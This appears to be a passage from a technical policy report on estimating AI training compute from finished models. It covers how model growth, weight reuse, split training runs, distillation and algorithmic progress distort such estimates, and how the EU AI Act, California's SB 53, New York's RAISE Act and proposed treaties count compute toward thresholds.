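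*What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (2026) describes deepening a model with new parts that at first contribute exactly zero to its outputs. Other methods stack copies of existing layers, which changes the outputs, and rely on further training to correct for this. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) found that widening mixture-of-experts models harmed their accuracy less than duplicating layers did.

Widening a model takes almost no compute, so it can mislead an inspector who counts parameters. The model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Widening it to 16 billion parameters leaves the loss at 2.022. An inspector who then solves the refitted law for tokens gets 1.8 trillion, and a compute estimate of only 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, because the extra parameters make the model look much less overtrained than it is. Exact duplicates would be easy to spot in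 the weights, but noise and some further training would make them less obvious.

When a developer does train the enlarged model, the savings are moderate. In papers from 2022 to 2024 that Pistillo and Villalobos collected, model expansion saved 20% to 76% of training compute, or an R of 1.25 to 4.2. The 76% saving was for an image model. The best result for a language model in the same study was about 60%, or an R of 2.5.

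Mallik and colleagues looked for the limits of the method, using language models with 14 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Doubling the parameter count gave the most reliable benefit. Beyond a certain growth factor, training from scratch did just as well. For a target model with 287 million parameters, that limit depended on the training compute and on whether the small model's own training counted:

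| Training compute (FLOP) | Largest useful growth, small model free | Largest useful growth, small model counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65 × 10¹⁸ | 12.4 times | 8.3 times |
| 4.0 × 10¹⁸ | 7.1 times | 4.4 times |
| 7.5 × 10¹⁸ | 5.3 times | 4.0 times |
| 9.9 × 10¹⁸ | 4.6 times | no gain |

The advantage shrinks as the run gets longer, and at the largest budgets it disappears if the small model's compute is counted. Liew and Kato saw a similar pattern when they doubled a 0.5-billion-parameter model by stacking. The enlarged model was ahead early on, but a model of the same size trained from scratch eventually overtook it. Beyond that point R is below 1, and inheritance makes an estimate of final-run compute too low.

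Large developers have rarely used growth, but Meituan, a Chinese company, used it for its LongCat-Flash model. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the team trained a half-size model on tens of billions of tokens, then stacked it to form the 28-layer model. In a smaller trial of the same method, the loss rose at first, then fell faster than usual and ended below that of a model started from random weights.

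A model can also grow within a single run. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) starts with a model of no layers or one layer and adds the rest during training. Each token takes less compute while the model is small, and the method was considerably more efficient than training at full size throughout. This saving lowers lineage compute as well as final-run compute, so it belongs under better methods (A), not R. It also means that the 6 × N × D rule overestimates compute when N is the final parameter count. If a model has 0.5 billion parameters for the first 80% of its tokens and 8 billion for the rest, the average is 2 billion, and an inspector who uses the final count gets a figure four times too high.

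### Reusing trained agents

The largest savings in the older literature come from reinforcement learning for games and simulated control tasks, where a program called an agent learns to choose actions by trial and error. In kickstarting, a new agent learns from its own rewards and, at first, also from the choices of an already trained agent, the teacher. The developer reduces the teacher's influence over time, so the new agent can outperform it. Kickstarting is related to distillation because it passes on the teacher's behaviour rather than its weights.

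In *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018) trained a new agent on 30 tasks in three-dimensional game worlds. With a specialist teacher for each task, the agent reached half the human score after 0.85 billion frames of play. An agent trained from scratch needed 8.14 billion frames, 9.58 times as many. These counts exclude the frames used to train the teachers.

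With a single small teacher, whose final score was about 40 on a scale where humans score 100, the saving was much smaller for a target above the teacher's own score. The new agent reached a score of 30 with 6.9 times fewer frames, but a score of 50 with only 1.5 times fewer.

In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) reused the weights of an agent that had learned Atari games over 200 million frames. They switched it to better learning methods, and after 20 million more frames it matched an agent trained from scratch for 400 million. The saving was 20-fold counting only the new training and 1.8-fold counting the original 200 million frames as well, and some of the saving came from the better methods. They then used the improved agent to teach a larger, more modern one, which needed about half as many frames as it would have from scratch. Pistillo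 and Villalobos put the savings from this work at 10- to 15-fold for matching an earlier agent and 2- to 5-fold for surpassing it.

Results on other tests in the same study varied more. On a task in which a simulated human figure learns to run, the reused agent's lead disappeared after 10 million steps. On a balloon-navigation task, no agent trained from scratch matched the existing one within the available budget, so the saving could not be calculated. Most of these results count frames or steps, which are proportional to FLOP only when the networks compared are the same size. They are also a weak guide to reinforcement learning on language models, because that already starts from a pretrained model.

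### Why reuse helps little with a much larger model

*The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (Matthew Barnett, Epoch AI, 2023) defines adjusted compute as the compute that training from scratch would have needed to reach the same performance. The ratio of adjusted compute to the compute actually used measures the benefit of reuse. It equals R if reuse is the only difference between the two ways of training.

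In Barnett's model, each new generation starts from the one before:

adjusted compute = real compute of the new run + α × adjusted compute of the previous model

Here α is the share of the earlier work that carries over, between 0 and 1. If real compute grows by a factor r with each generation, the ratio settles at r/(r − α). Epoch AI put growth at 4.2-fold a year in 2023. If r is 4.2, the ratio is only 4.2/3.2, or about 1.3, even if everything carries over (α = 1), because the earlier models used too little compute to contribute much. Seferis and Fist (2026) make the same point in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. If a future model takes 100 times as much compute as current ones, starting from a current model would save about 1%.

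Reusing weights may help even less than this. Old weights come with an old architecture, so a developer who keeps building on them cannot take full advantage of newer designs. Epoch AI therefore expected developers to reuse weights for a few generations at most.

### When the starting model is already strong enough

The same arithmetic gives very different answers for a developer who wants only a small improvement. If a share s of the target's adjusted compute comes from the starting model, R is 1/(1 − s):

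| Share that comes from the starting model | R |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 |
| 24% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 100% | no limit |

Barnett's figure of 1.3 applies to a company that trains ever larger models at the 2023 rate of growth. A company that follows the leaders can start from an open model that is already about as good as it needs. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and published the weights. Another company can fine-tune that model with 1% of the original compute. The result's lineage compute exceeds a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, although the second company's own run used far less.

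The argument also weakens for the leaders if their training runs stop growing, and OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. If every generation used the same compute and everything carried over, the ratio would be 2 for the second model and 5 for the fifth. Better methods would lower the ratio, because they reduce the compute needed to reproduce the old model's abilities from scratch. At the 2.5-fold yearly improvement that Epoch AI assumed in 2023, the ratio would level off at about 1.7.

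### Splitting one run into several

Starting from existing weights also lets a developer divide a large run into parts. Suppose the legal limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and a developer wants to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20% above the limit. The developer trains on a third of the text, saves the weights and ends the job. It then continues from the saved weights at a second cloud company, and later at a third company.

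| Run | Starting weights | Compute of this run (FLOP) | Lineage compute so far (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | From run 1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | From run 2 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

No single run reaches half the limit. If the developer also saves the internal state of the training program, the finished model is essentially the same as one trained in a single long run. An inspector who estimates 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is right about the total compute used across the lineage, but that is three times the compute of the last run. If three companies each did one run and passed the weights on, the estimate would also be three times the compute each company used.

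Developers stop and restart training after every crash, so a restart is not suspicious in itself. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five, for ten months and repeatedly transferred the trained weights into altered or enlarged networks to avoid training from scratch. A rule that treated each restart as a new run would split almost every large project into small ones.

Seferis and Fist call the deliberate version compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank payments to stay below a reporting limit. They propose that cloud companies verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body, which would add up each customer's successive jobs. A job would count as possible training if its total operations, its speed or the bandwidth between its machines exceeded a set threshold. For a limit of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ total operations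 per job. For a limit of 10²⁵, the same ratio gives a threshold of 10²³, so all three runs in the example would count and their sum would trigger an inspection.

The proposal works only if few cloud companies can host such runs and those companies share information across borders. Because it adds up each customer's jobs separately, it could miss three companies that pass weights to one another. It would also miss the compute used to train a model the customer had downloaded.

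An estimate made from the finished model would have to be accurate to within 20% to tell 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP from a limit of 10²⁵, but even Epoch AI's "Confident" grade allows for an error of a factor of 3. A perfect estimate would still give only the total compute, not the number of training runs or who carried them out.

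## What happens when training methods improve faster than the reference models?

A developer that starts from someone else's weights saves compute in its own run, but the saved FLOP still count toward the lineage total. Better training methods lower both totals. If a developer reaches the same ability with a quarter of the compute, nobody performs the other three quarters. An analyst who relies on older reference models will then overestimate both final-run and lineage compute.

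Algorithmic progress means the improvements in methods and data that make such savings possible. These include new architectures, better selection of training text, better ways of adjusting the weights and new stages of training. Algorithmic progress raises A in the bookkeeping formula.

### How quickly reference models go out of date

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. If the reference models needed 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain benchmark score, then at that rate a developer would need 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year later and 10²⁴ FLOP two years later. An analyst who still uses the old reference models will estimate 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each time, which is 6 times too high after one year and 36 times too high after two. Under a legal limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer in the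 second year would appear to have broken the limit after using only a tenth of it.

If methods improve by a factor g each year and the reference models' methods are t years older than the developer's, then A = g^t. The error therefore depends heavily on the yearly rate:

| Yearly improvement | Methods 6 months older | 1 year older | 2 years older |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Epoch AI's assumption in 2023) | 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
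| 6-fold | 2.4 | 6 | 36 |
| 20-fold | 4.5 | 20 | 400 |

Waste and overtraining offset only part of this effect. Overtraining at the level of recent open models makes an estimate too low by a factor of a little over 2, but sixfold annual progress in training methods cancels that in about five months. It cancels even the factor of 5.5 for the 8-billion-parameter model in less than a year.

An analyst can correct for progress by dividing the estimate by g^t, but g is uncertain. If the reference models' methods are two years out of date, an analyst who assumes sixfold yearly progress divides by 36. The corrected figure is about 6 times too low if the true rate was 2.5-fold, and still 11 times too high if it was 20-fold. Individual developers can also be well ahead of the average or behind it. The correction therefore gives a better central estimate, but not a lower bound.

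Newer reference models would reduce the problem, but they are hard to get. A reference model's training compute must be known, and IT之家 reports that the leading developers usually keep theirs secret for competitive reasons. Many usable reference models therefore come from developers who publish their work, who may not have the best methods, so a reference model released last month can still be a year behind.

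### Catching up with an existing ability

Some analysts instead measure how quickly the least compute needed to match a given level of ability falls after the first model reaches that level. This catch-up rate is usually higher than the overall rate of algorithmic progress, and its size is disputed.

One analyst grouped models by ability and found that the least compute used to train a model at each level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how the levels were averaged. After allowing for the method's weaknesses, the analyst's best guess was a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. An earlier guess of 3 considered only pretraining.

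A critic objected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which many people think used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The analyst removed both and still got 16-fold by one average and 44-fold by the other, and the critic withdrew that objection. But the critic also pointed out that the rates for individual levels of ability ranged from 1.15-fold to more than 19,000-fold, which suggests that the method is unreliable. The critic still agreed with the analyst that 3-fold was too low, and forecast that the least compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026.

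The catch-up rate is higher partly because it compares the first model to reach an ability with the later model that reached it using the least compute. The first model may have come from a wasteful run. The later one may have been trained on the first one's outputs, or its developer may have trained it specifically for the benchmark. In the bookkeeping formula, a catch-up rate mixes the W of the first model with the A and R of the later ones.

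The right rate depends on the model under study. The catch-up rate is more relevant for a follower whose abilities match those of an older leading model, because the follower has had the same opportunities to copy and specialise. A new leading model has nothing to catch up with, so the analyst has to extend the compute curve beyond the reference models and correct for better methods at the overall rate.

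### Progress at an uneven pace

Neither rate is constant. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Growth in the best score reflects both better methods and larger training runs, so it doesn't give A directly. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress to algorithms. If pretraining compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a 60% share implies that methods improve 9- or 10-fold a year, faster than the sixfold estimate.

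Pretraining progress also jumped in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worries that the change of slope is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible, since OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

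In his reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov takes Anthropic's losses as a sign that new pretraining methods became available during 2026, and estimates that they reduce the compute needed by about a factor of 3. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer with those methods could match it with 10²⁶ FLOP. An analyst who used Fable 5 as a reference model would then overestimate that developer's compute by a factor of 3 within months of Fable 5's release.

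### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude

Anthropic said, through both Sam McCandlish and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, that most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, often considerably less. Some of the models below 10²⁶ FLOP had advanced the frontier of AI abilities.

According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan attributes most of the growth in ability to algorithmic progress. Total training compute is therefore a much poorer guide to a model's ability than pretraining loss. Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any run above 10²⁶ FLOP. An analyst who kept the same reference models would then produce ever higher compute estimates even though the runs were no longer growing.

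Anthropic had corrected an outside estimate before. In March 2025, the writer Ethan Mollick added a note to an article on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to the note, Anthropic had told him that the model would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger. At the chip prices and speeds that Denain and Wu assume, $30 million buys between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so an estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP would have been between 4 and 20 times too high.

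### How a guess of 3 × 10²⁶ came apart

Nesov had earlier guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After the disclosure, Nesov concluded that versions 4.5 to 4.8 had probably taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and reviewed the assumptions.

The guess was based on the price Anthropic charges per output token, not on the weights, the loss or test scores. Subtracting a plausible profit margin from that price gives the cost of producing a token, which depends on the number of active parameters and on how fully the chips are used. Nesov assumed the chips ran at 60–70% of their capacity, which gave about 650 billion active parameters. At 120 training tokens per active parameter, the model would have needed 78 trillion tokens, and the rule of 6 then gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

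Nesov now suspects that four of the assumptions were wrong:

| Assumption | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Chip utilisation when serving users | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format in training | FP8 | BF16 |
| Compute by the rule of 6 (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

Less efficient use of the chips makes each token more expensive, so a given price implies a smaller model. The smaller size lowers the compute through both N and D, since Nesov sets the number of tokens in proportion to the size. Together these two effects account for a factor of about 2.1, and halving the tokens per parameter accounts for the other factor of 2.

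The hardware part of the guess depends on the number format. FP8 stores each number in 8 bits, half as many as BF16. An Nvidia H100 chip performs FP8 operations about twice as fast as BF16 operations, so an analyst who wrongly assumes FP8 will overestimate how many operations a given set of chips performed. Nesov's earlier guess corresponded to about 50,000 H100s working in FP8. The revised guess corresponds to 25,000 working in BF16, which perform a quarter as many operations in the same time.

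Nesov adjusted four unknowns to fit one published ceiling, so other combinations would fit just as well. For example, a model with 650 billion active parameters, trained on 35 tokens per active parameter, would also use less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Similar reasoning gives a higher figure for the larger Claude Mythos. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* supposes that Anthropic designed Mythos for Google's TPUv7 chips, and guesses from the chips' memory that it has about 10 trillion parameters, perhaps 800 billion of them active. By the rule of 6, that implies 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 60 tokens per active parameter and 4.6 × 10²⁶ at 120.

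None of these corrections directly involves better training methods, so Nesov's error is weak evidence about A, even though Kaplan and McCandlish credit better algorithms for much of Claude's progress. Nesov's estimate used no reference models, so it does show that an estimate can be too high by a factor of 4 or more even when reference models are not the source of the error.

### What Anthropic has not published

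Anthropic gave a compute ceiling for most of the 2026 models but did not say which ones, and it gave no total for any of them. The size of the errors in outside estimates is therefore unknown. An estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be about 3 times too high for a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 10 times too high for one that took 3 × 10²⁵.

Anthropic also has not explained whether the figures include the compute used to train a teacher model or to generate machine-written text. McCandlish clarified that they include post-training, which may or may not cover either. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 may have gained some of its ability through distillation from Mythos 5, a larger model.

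A forensic estimate that is too high for the final run can be either too high or too low for lineage compute, which also counts the training of any teacher models. Suppose an analyst estimates 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP from a model's test scores, but the final run took 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, none of it wasted. If better methods explain the whole difference, lineage compute is also 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the estimate is 4 times too high for both totals. If the model instead learned from a teacher that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, lineage compute is at least 3.75 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate is then below lineage compute, although it is still 4 times the compute of the final run.

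Project compute is probably much larger than the disclosed figures. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, machine-written data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. Some of those experiments produce the better methods that shorten the final run. If Anthropic's final runs took about a tenth of its research compute, as OpenAI's spending suggests its own did, a final run of 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would imply a project total of about 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then still be a lower bound on project compute.

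### Why reinforcement learning separates loss from ability

Better pretraining methods lower the loss and tend to raise test scores, so they push up both main kinds of forensic estimate, those based on loss and those based on test scores. Better reinforcement learning raises test scores but leaves the pretraining loss unchanged, because Kaplan and other researchers measure that loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it pushes up only the estimates based on test scores.

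Four OpenAI models show how far the two measures can diverge. The losses come from Pachocki. 机器之心 reports them together with Anthropic's internal capability scores, and the last column gives the scores from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which are for o1 and o3 at their "high" setting:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score | Rosetta Stone score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
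| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |

The two capability scales use different units but place the models in the same order, with nearly the same relative gaps. They are not fully independent, because Anthropic's scale is its own version of Epoch AI's index, which uses the Rosetta Stone method.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 on GPT-4o, which would explain the equal losses. Yet o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, compared with 50%. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, so o1's true total would be at most about 1.1 times GPT-4o's.

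An analyst who relied on loss would estimate the same compute for GPT-4o and o1, which is nearly right. An estimate based on test scores could be far too high. On the Rosetta Stone scale, o1 is 0.51 units above GPT-4o, and the leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals about 11 months of progress. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining compute grows 4- to 5-fold a year. Combined with a sixfold yearly improvement in methods, this makes a year of progress equivalent to roughly 27 times as much compute, and 11 months to about 20 times. If the reference models all lacked reasoning training, the analyst might therefore estimate that o1 used 20 times GPT-4o's compute. This conversion is rough because the sixfold rate may already reflect some of the gains from reasoning training.

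Part of o1's advantage also comes from reasoning longer before each answer, which uses compute when the model is run, not when it is trained. An analyst who lets a reasoning model think at length and compares its score with the scores of models that answer immediately will count the gain from that reasoning as extra training compute.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows the effect of training more clearly, because its developers tracked one model throughout. It scored 10% on a competition mathematics test at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. Epoch AI estimates that this stage used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining. The model's total compute therefore rose by only 20%, while an estimate based on that test would have risen far more.

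Anthropic's models show the same separation between loss and capability over a longer period. In Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their capability scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5. An analyst who estimated compute from loss would get the same figure for all three models, while one who used benchmarks would infer that compute grew with each release.

For o1, the true figure lies between the two estimates, because most of the improvement over GPT-4o came from post-training. When pretraining methods have improved too, both estimates are too high. For example, if a developer's pretraining methods are 3 times better than those of the reference models and its reasoning training is also new, the lower estimate can still be 3 times the true figure.

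The relationship between loss and ability also changes over time, so an analyst cannot rely on a fixed conversion between them. 机器之心 reports that the sharp fall in OpenAI's losses in 2026 did not bring an equal acceleration in the capability index.

### Cheaper methods that nobody has found yet

Finished training runs show that a certain amount of compute is enough to reach a certain ability, but no number of them can show that less would have been too little. A strict lower bound based on ability would need a proof that no training method, known or unknown, could have produced an equally capable model with fewer FLOP, and nobody has such a proof.

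Even stating what the proof should cover would be hard. A developer could produce any given file of weights without training by writing down the same numbers, so the proof would have to be about how one could find good weights without already having them. That requires assumptions about what the developer knows and which other models it can use, and an inspector cannot determine either from the finished model.

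Scaling laws do not solve this problem. The Chinchilla law gives the least compute needed to reach a given loss, but only for models built and trained as Hoffmann and colleagues' were. Such a minimum can fall. Within months of describing Gopher, DeepMind published the Chinchilla research, which pointed to a mix of parameters and text that needs about half the compute to reach Gopher's loss.

Statistical bounds such as Zhang and colleagues' 98% curve have the same limitation, because they cover only the methods in their sample.

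An analyst can still give a bound relative to known methods. For example, a tenth of the reference estimate is a lower bound if the developer's methods are no more than 10 times as efficient as those of the reference models, the developer inherited nothing, and W is at least 1. As methods improve, this tenfold margin lasts about 30 months at 2.5-fold progress a year, 15 months at sixfold, and 9 months at 20-fold.

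Unpublished methods further shorten the time a margin lasts. If a developer's methods are already 3 times better than those behind the reference models, sixfold progress uses up the rest of the margin in about 8 months. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the algorithm research, so a margin based on past rates may run out sooner than planned.

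## Which compute do laws and agreements count, and how does that change the answer?

A compute threshold consists of a number and a definition of what counts towards it. Two laws could use the same number, yet a model could exceed the threshold under only one of them, because that law counts the compute a teacher model used to write training text and the other doesn't. The same forensic estimate can then be too high under one law and too low under the other.

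### The EU's cumulative total

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", such as evaluating the models and reporting serious incidents. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model is capable enough to pose this risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can change this threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. It can also classify a model by benchmarks or by its own decision, so an underestimate of compute does not necessarily free a developer from these duties.

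Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the act, extends the compute total to all activities intended to improve the model before deployment. Pistillo and Villalobos note that its examples are pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data that other models produced). But they find nothing in the act specifically about model reuse, so it is unclear whether the compute used to train a teacher model counts.

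Suppose the earlier 8-billion-parameter student learned from text written by its 400-billion-parameter teacher. The EU total includes the compute used to write that text, so it would be about 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If the methods were otherwise ordinary, the highest possible estimate from the student's loss would be 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 7 times the final run's compute but less than half of the EU total.

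An estimate can also be too high. The company in the opening example used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a student on a competitor's outputs, which took another 10²⁴ FLOP to produce. If producing those outputs counts, the EU total is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the analyst's estimate of 10²⁵ is more than 3 times too high.

When a student model trains once on text generated entirely by its teacher, generating the text takes N_T/(3 × N_S) times as much compute as training the student, where N_T and N_S are the teacher's and student's active parameter counts. Generation therefore takes more compute than training only if the teacher has more than 3 times as many active parameters as the student. It is less clear whether the teacher's compute counts when the teacher only supplies probabilities for existing text. Epoch AI treats this as a different technique from synthetic data, but the recital's wording seems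 broad enough to include it.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties for the modified model if, as a guide, its own training used more than a third of the original model's compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold.

An inspector could hardly enforce this rule from the finished model alone. Suppose a company continues training Llama 3.1 405B on a third more text, about 5 trillion tokens. This takes 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP but lowers the predicted loss by only about 0.003, well within the measurement errors discussed earlier. Even a perfect estimate of the finished model's total compute would be 4 times the company's share, and the ratio would be larger for any smaller modification.

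### American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most advanced AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* gives the law's thresholds as 10²⁶ FLOP for the model and $500 million in annual revenue for the company. Executive Order 14110, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, also used the 10²⁶ figure but left unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

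The total under California's SB 53 explicitly includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Splitting a run into three parts or starting from existing weights therefore doesn't lower the total. But teacher models and machine-written text don't appear in the definition, so the 8-billion-parameter student's Californian total is only the 4.8 × 10²² FLOP of its own run, about an eighteenth of the EU total.

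The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. At the chip prices and speeds that Denain and Wu assume, $5 million buys roughly 8 × 10²³ to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a distilled model could fall under the law with roughly 0.8 to 4 per cent of the main compute threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it in 2026 to be closer to California's law, so the distillation clause may not be in the law now in force.

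An abandoned draft of California's SB 1047 came closest to the quantity that a forensic estimate measures. The May 2024 version would have covered models expected to perform as well, on common benchmarks, as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This test is a reference estimate, with the models of 2024 as the reference models. It would have counted a distilled student or an unusually efficient model by its ability, so neither A nor R would have caused error. Legislators removed the clause before passing the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final version.

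### Limits in proposed international agreements

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. The post-training ban would limit how far a developer could improve an existing model. An estimate of compute based on a model's ability could help enforce the first limit, but it would usually be far too high as an estimate of post-training compute, because most of a finished model's ability comes from pretraining.

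The recursive definition in *Keep the Future Human* is much broader and counts the compute behind every AI output that fed into the model. A developer could hardly work out that total for ordinary web text, much of which other models may have written. But for a distilled model, the definition counts all of the teacher's compute, which generally removes distillation's advantage over direct training and makes an estimate based on the model's ability much less likely to be too high.

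### Proposals to close the gaps

Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer uses to create a model, including compute spent on teacher models, data preparation and discarded versions. This covers more than the computation that led to the finished weights, so it is closer to project compute than to lineage compute. They would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, as long as it doesn't also make the model more capable. Developers would submit itemised accounts, with estimates where they lack exact figures.

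One cited example of a count that is too narrow is DeepSeek's report that its V3 model cost less than $6 million. That figure left out R1, the teacher model whose reasoning V3 had learned from. But DeepSeek had built R1 on V3's own base model, so adding the two models' totals would count the base model's pretraining twice.

Casper and colleagues would also exempt models and data that anyone can download for free. Their histories are often impossible to trace, and everyone already has access to the abilities they provide. To stop a developer from publishing a half-finished model just to exclude its compute from the total, they suggest still counting anything that the same developer released within about the previous six months. If a company fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's training compute counts under SB 53 but not under this proposal, so an estimate from the finished model could be a hundred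 times too high under the proposal.

Pistillo and Villalobos offer two ways to deal with distilled models. The first applies the law to a student whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. Regulators then don't have to divide the teacher's compute among its students. But a student that took 4.8 × 10²² FLOP to train would face the same duties as a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and one large teacher could bring hundreds of small models under the law.

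The regulator would also need to know the teacher's compute, which is hard to find out if the teacher belongs to another company. For example, Nesov's first guess for Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 would have brought their students under a threshold of 10²⁶, but the revised guess would not. A regulator might not even know there was a teacher, since a developer that collected a rival's outputs through fraudulent accounts is unlikely to disclose that it did so.

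Their second option lowers the threshold for a reused model by the compute saved, up to about tenfold. With the full reduction, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to 10²⁴ for a distilled model. If distillation saved at most a factor of 10, a forensic estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP supports a lower bound of 10²⁴, which equals the reduced threshold. The regulator can therefore compare the original estimate with the original threshold, as long as the model was distilled and its other methods were ordinary. The tenfold figure is rough, since it comes partly from student models about a tenth the size of their teachers.

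For fine-tuning, they would count the additional compute only if it exceeded 15% of the original training compute. They rounded this up from 14.4%, the increase they calculate would lower loss by a detectable 2%. But their formula ignores the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. The refitted Chinchilla law includes that part, and it implies that a 2% reduction for a model like Llama 3.1 405B takes about 50 times the original training compute. The 15% threshold may still be a convenient way to separate routine fine-tuning from retraining, but it isn't the point where an inspector could detect a difference in a large model's loss.

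### How the direction changes with the rule

The table shows how an estimate from ability usually compares with the compute that each rule counts, assuming the developer's methods are about as good as those behind the reference models. Better methods push the estimate upwards under every rule except the last, which is meant to capture ability.

| What counts | Where it appears | The estimate is usually | Reason |
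|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and post-training of one model | Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | Too high for distilled models, too low for overtrained ones | The teacher's compute is left out, and overtraining adds little ability |
| All training of the weights, including earlier developers' | California's SB 53 | The same, but reused weights cause no error | The original run counts, but a teacher's does not |
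| Training of the weights plus machine-written data | EU AI Act | Too high or too low | A large teacher may use more compute to write the text than the student uses to learn from it |
| The latest modification alone | EU guidelines for modifiers; draft treaty's post-training limit | Far too high | Most of the ability comes from earlier training |
| The teacher's compute | First proposal by Pistillo and Villalobos | Too low | A student seldom outperforms its teacher |
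| The whole lineage | *Keep the Future Human* | Too low | Every teacher counts in full |
| Everything the developer uses, except free public resources | Casper and colleagues | Too low, but far too high for a company that fine-tunes an open model | Experiments count, but downloaded weights do not |
| Compute that models of 2024 would have needed | Early draft of California's SB 1047 | About right | A reference estimate measures the same thing |

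### A lower threshold, or a test of ability

California's SB 53 excludes models below a compute threshold, but the legislature acknowledged in a finding in the bill, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be needed. An analysis by the California Assembly lists this exclusion among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

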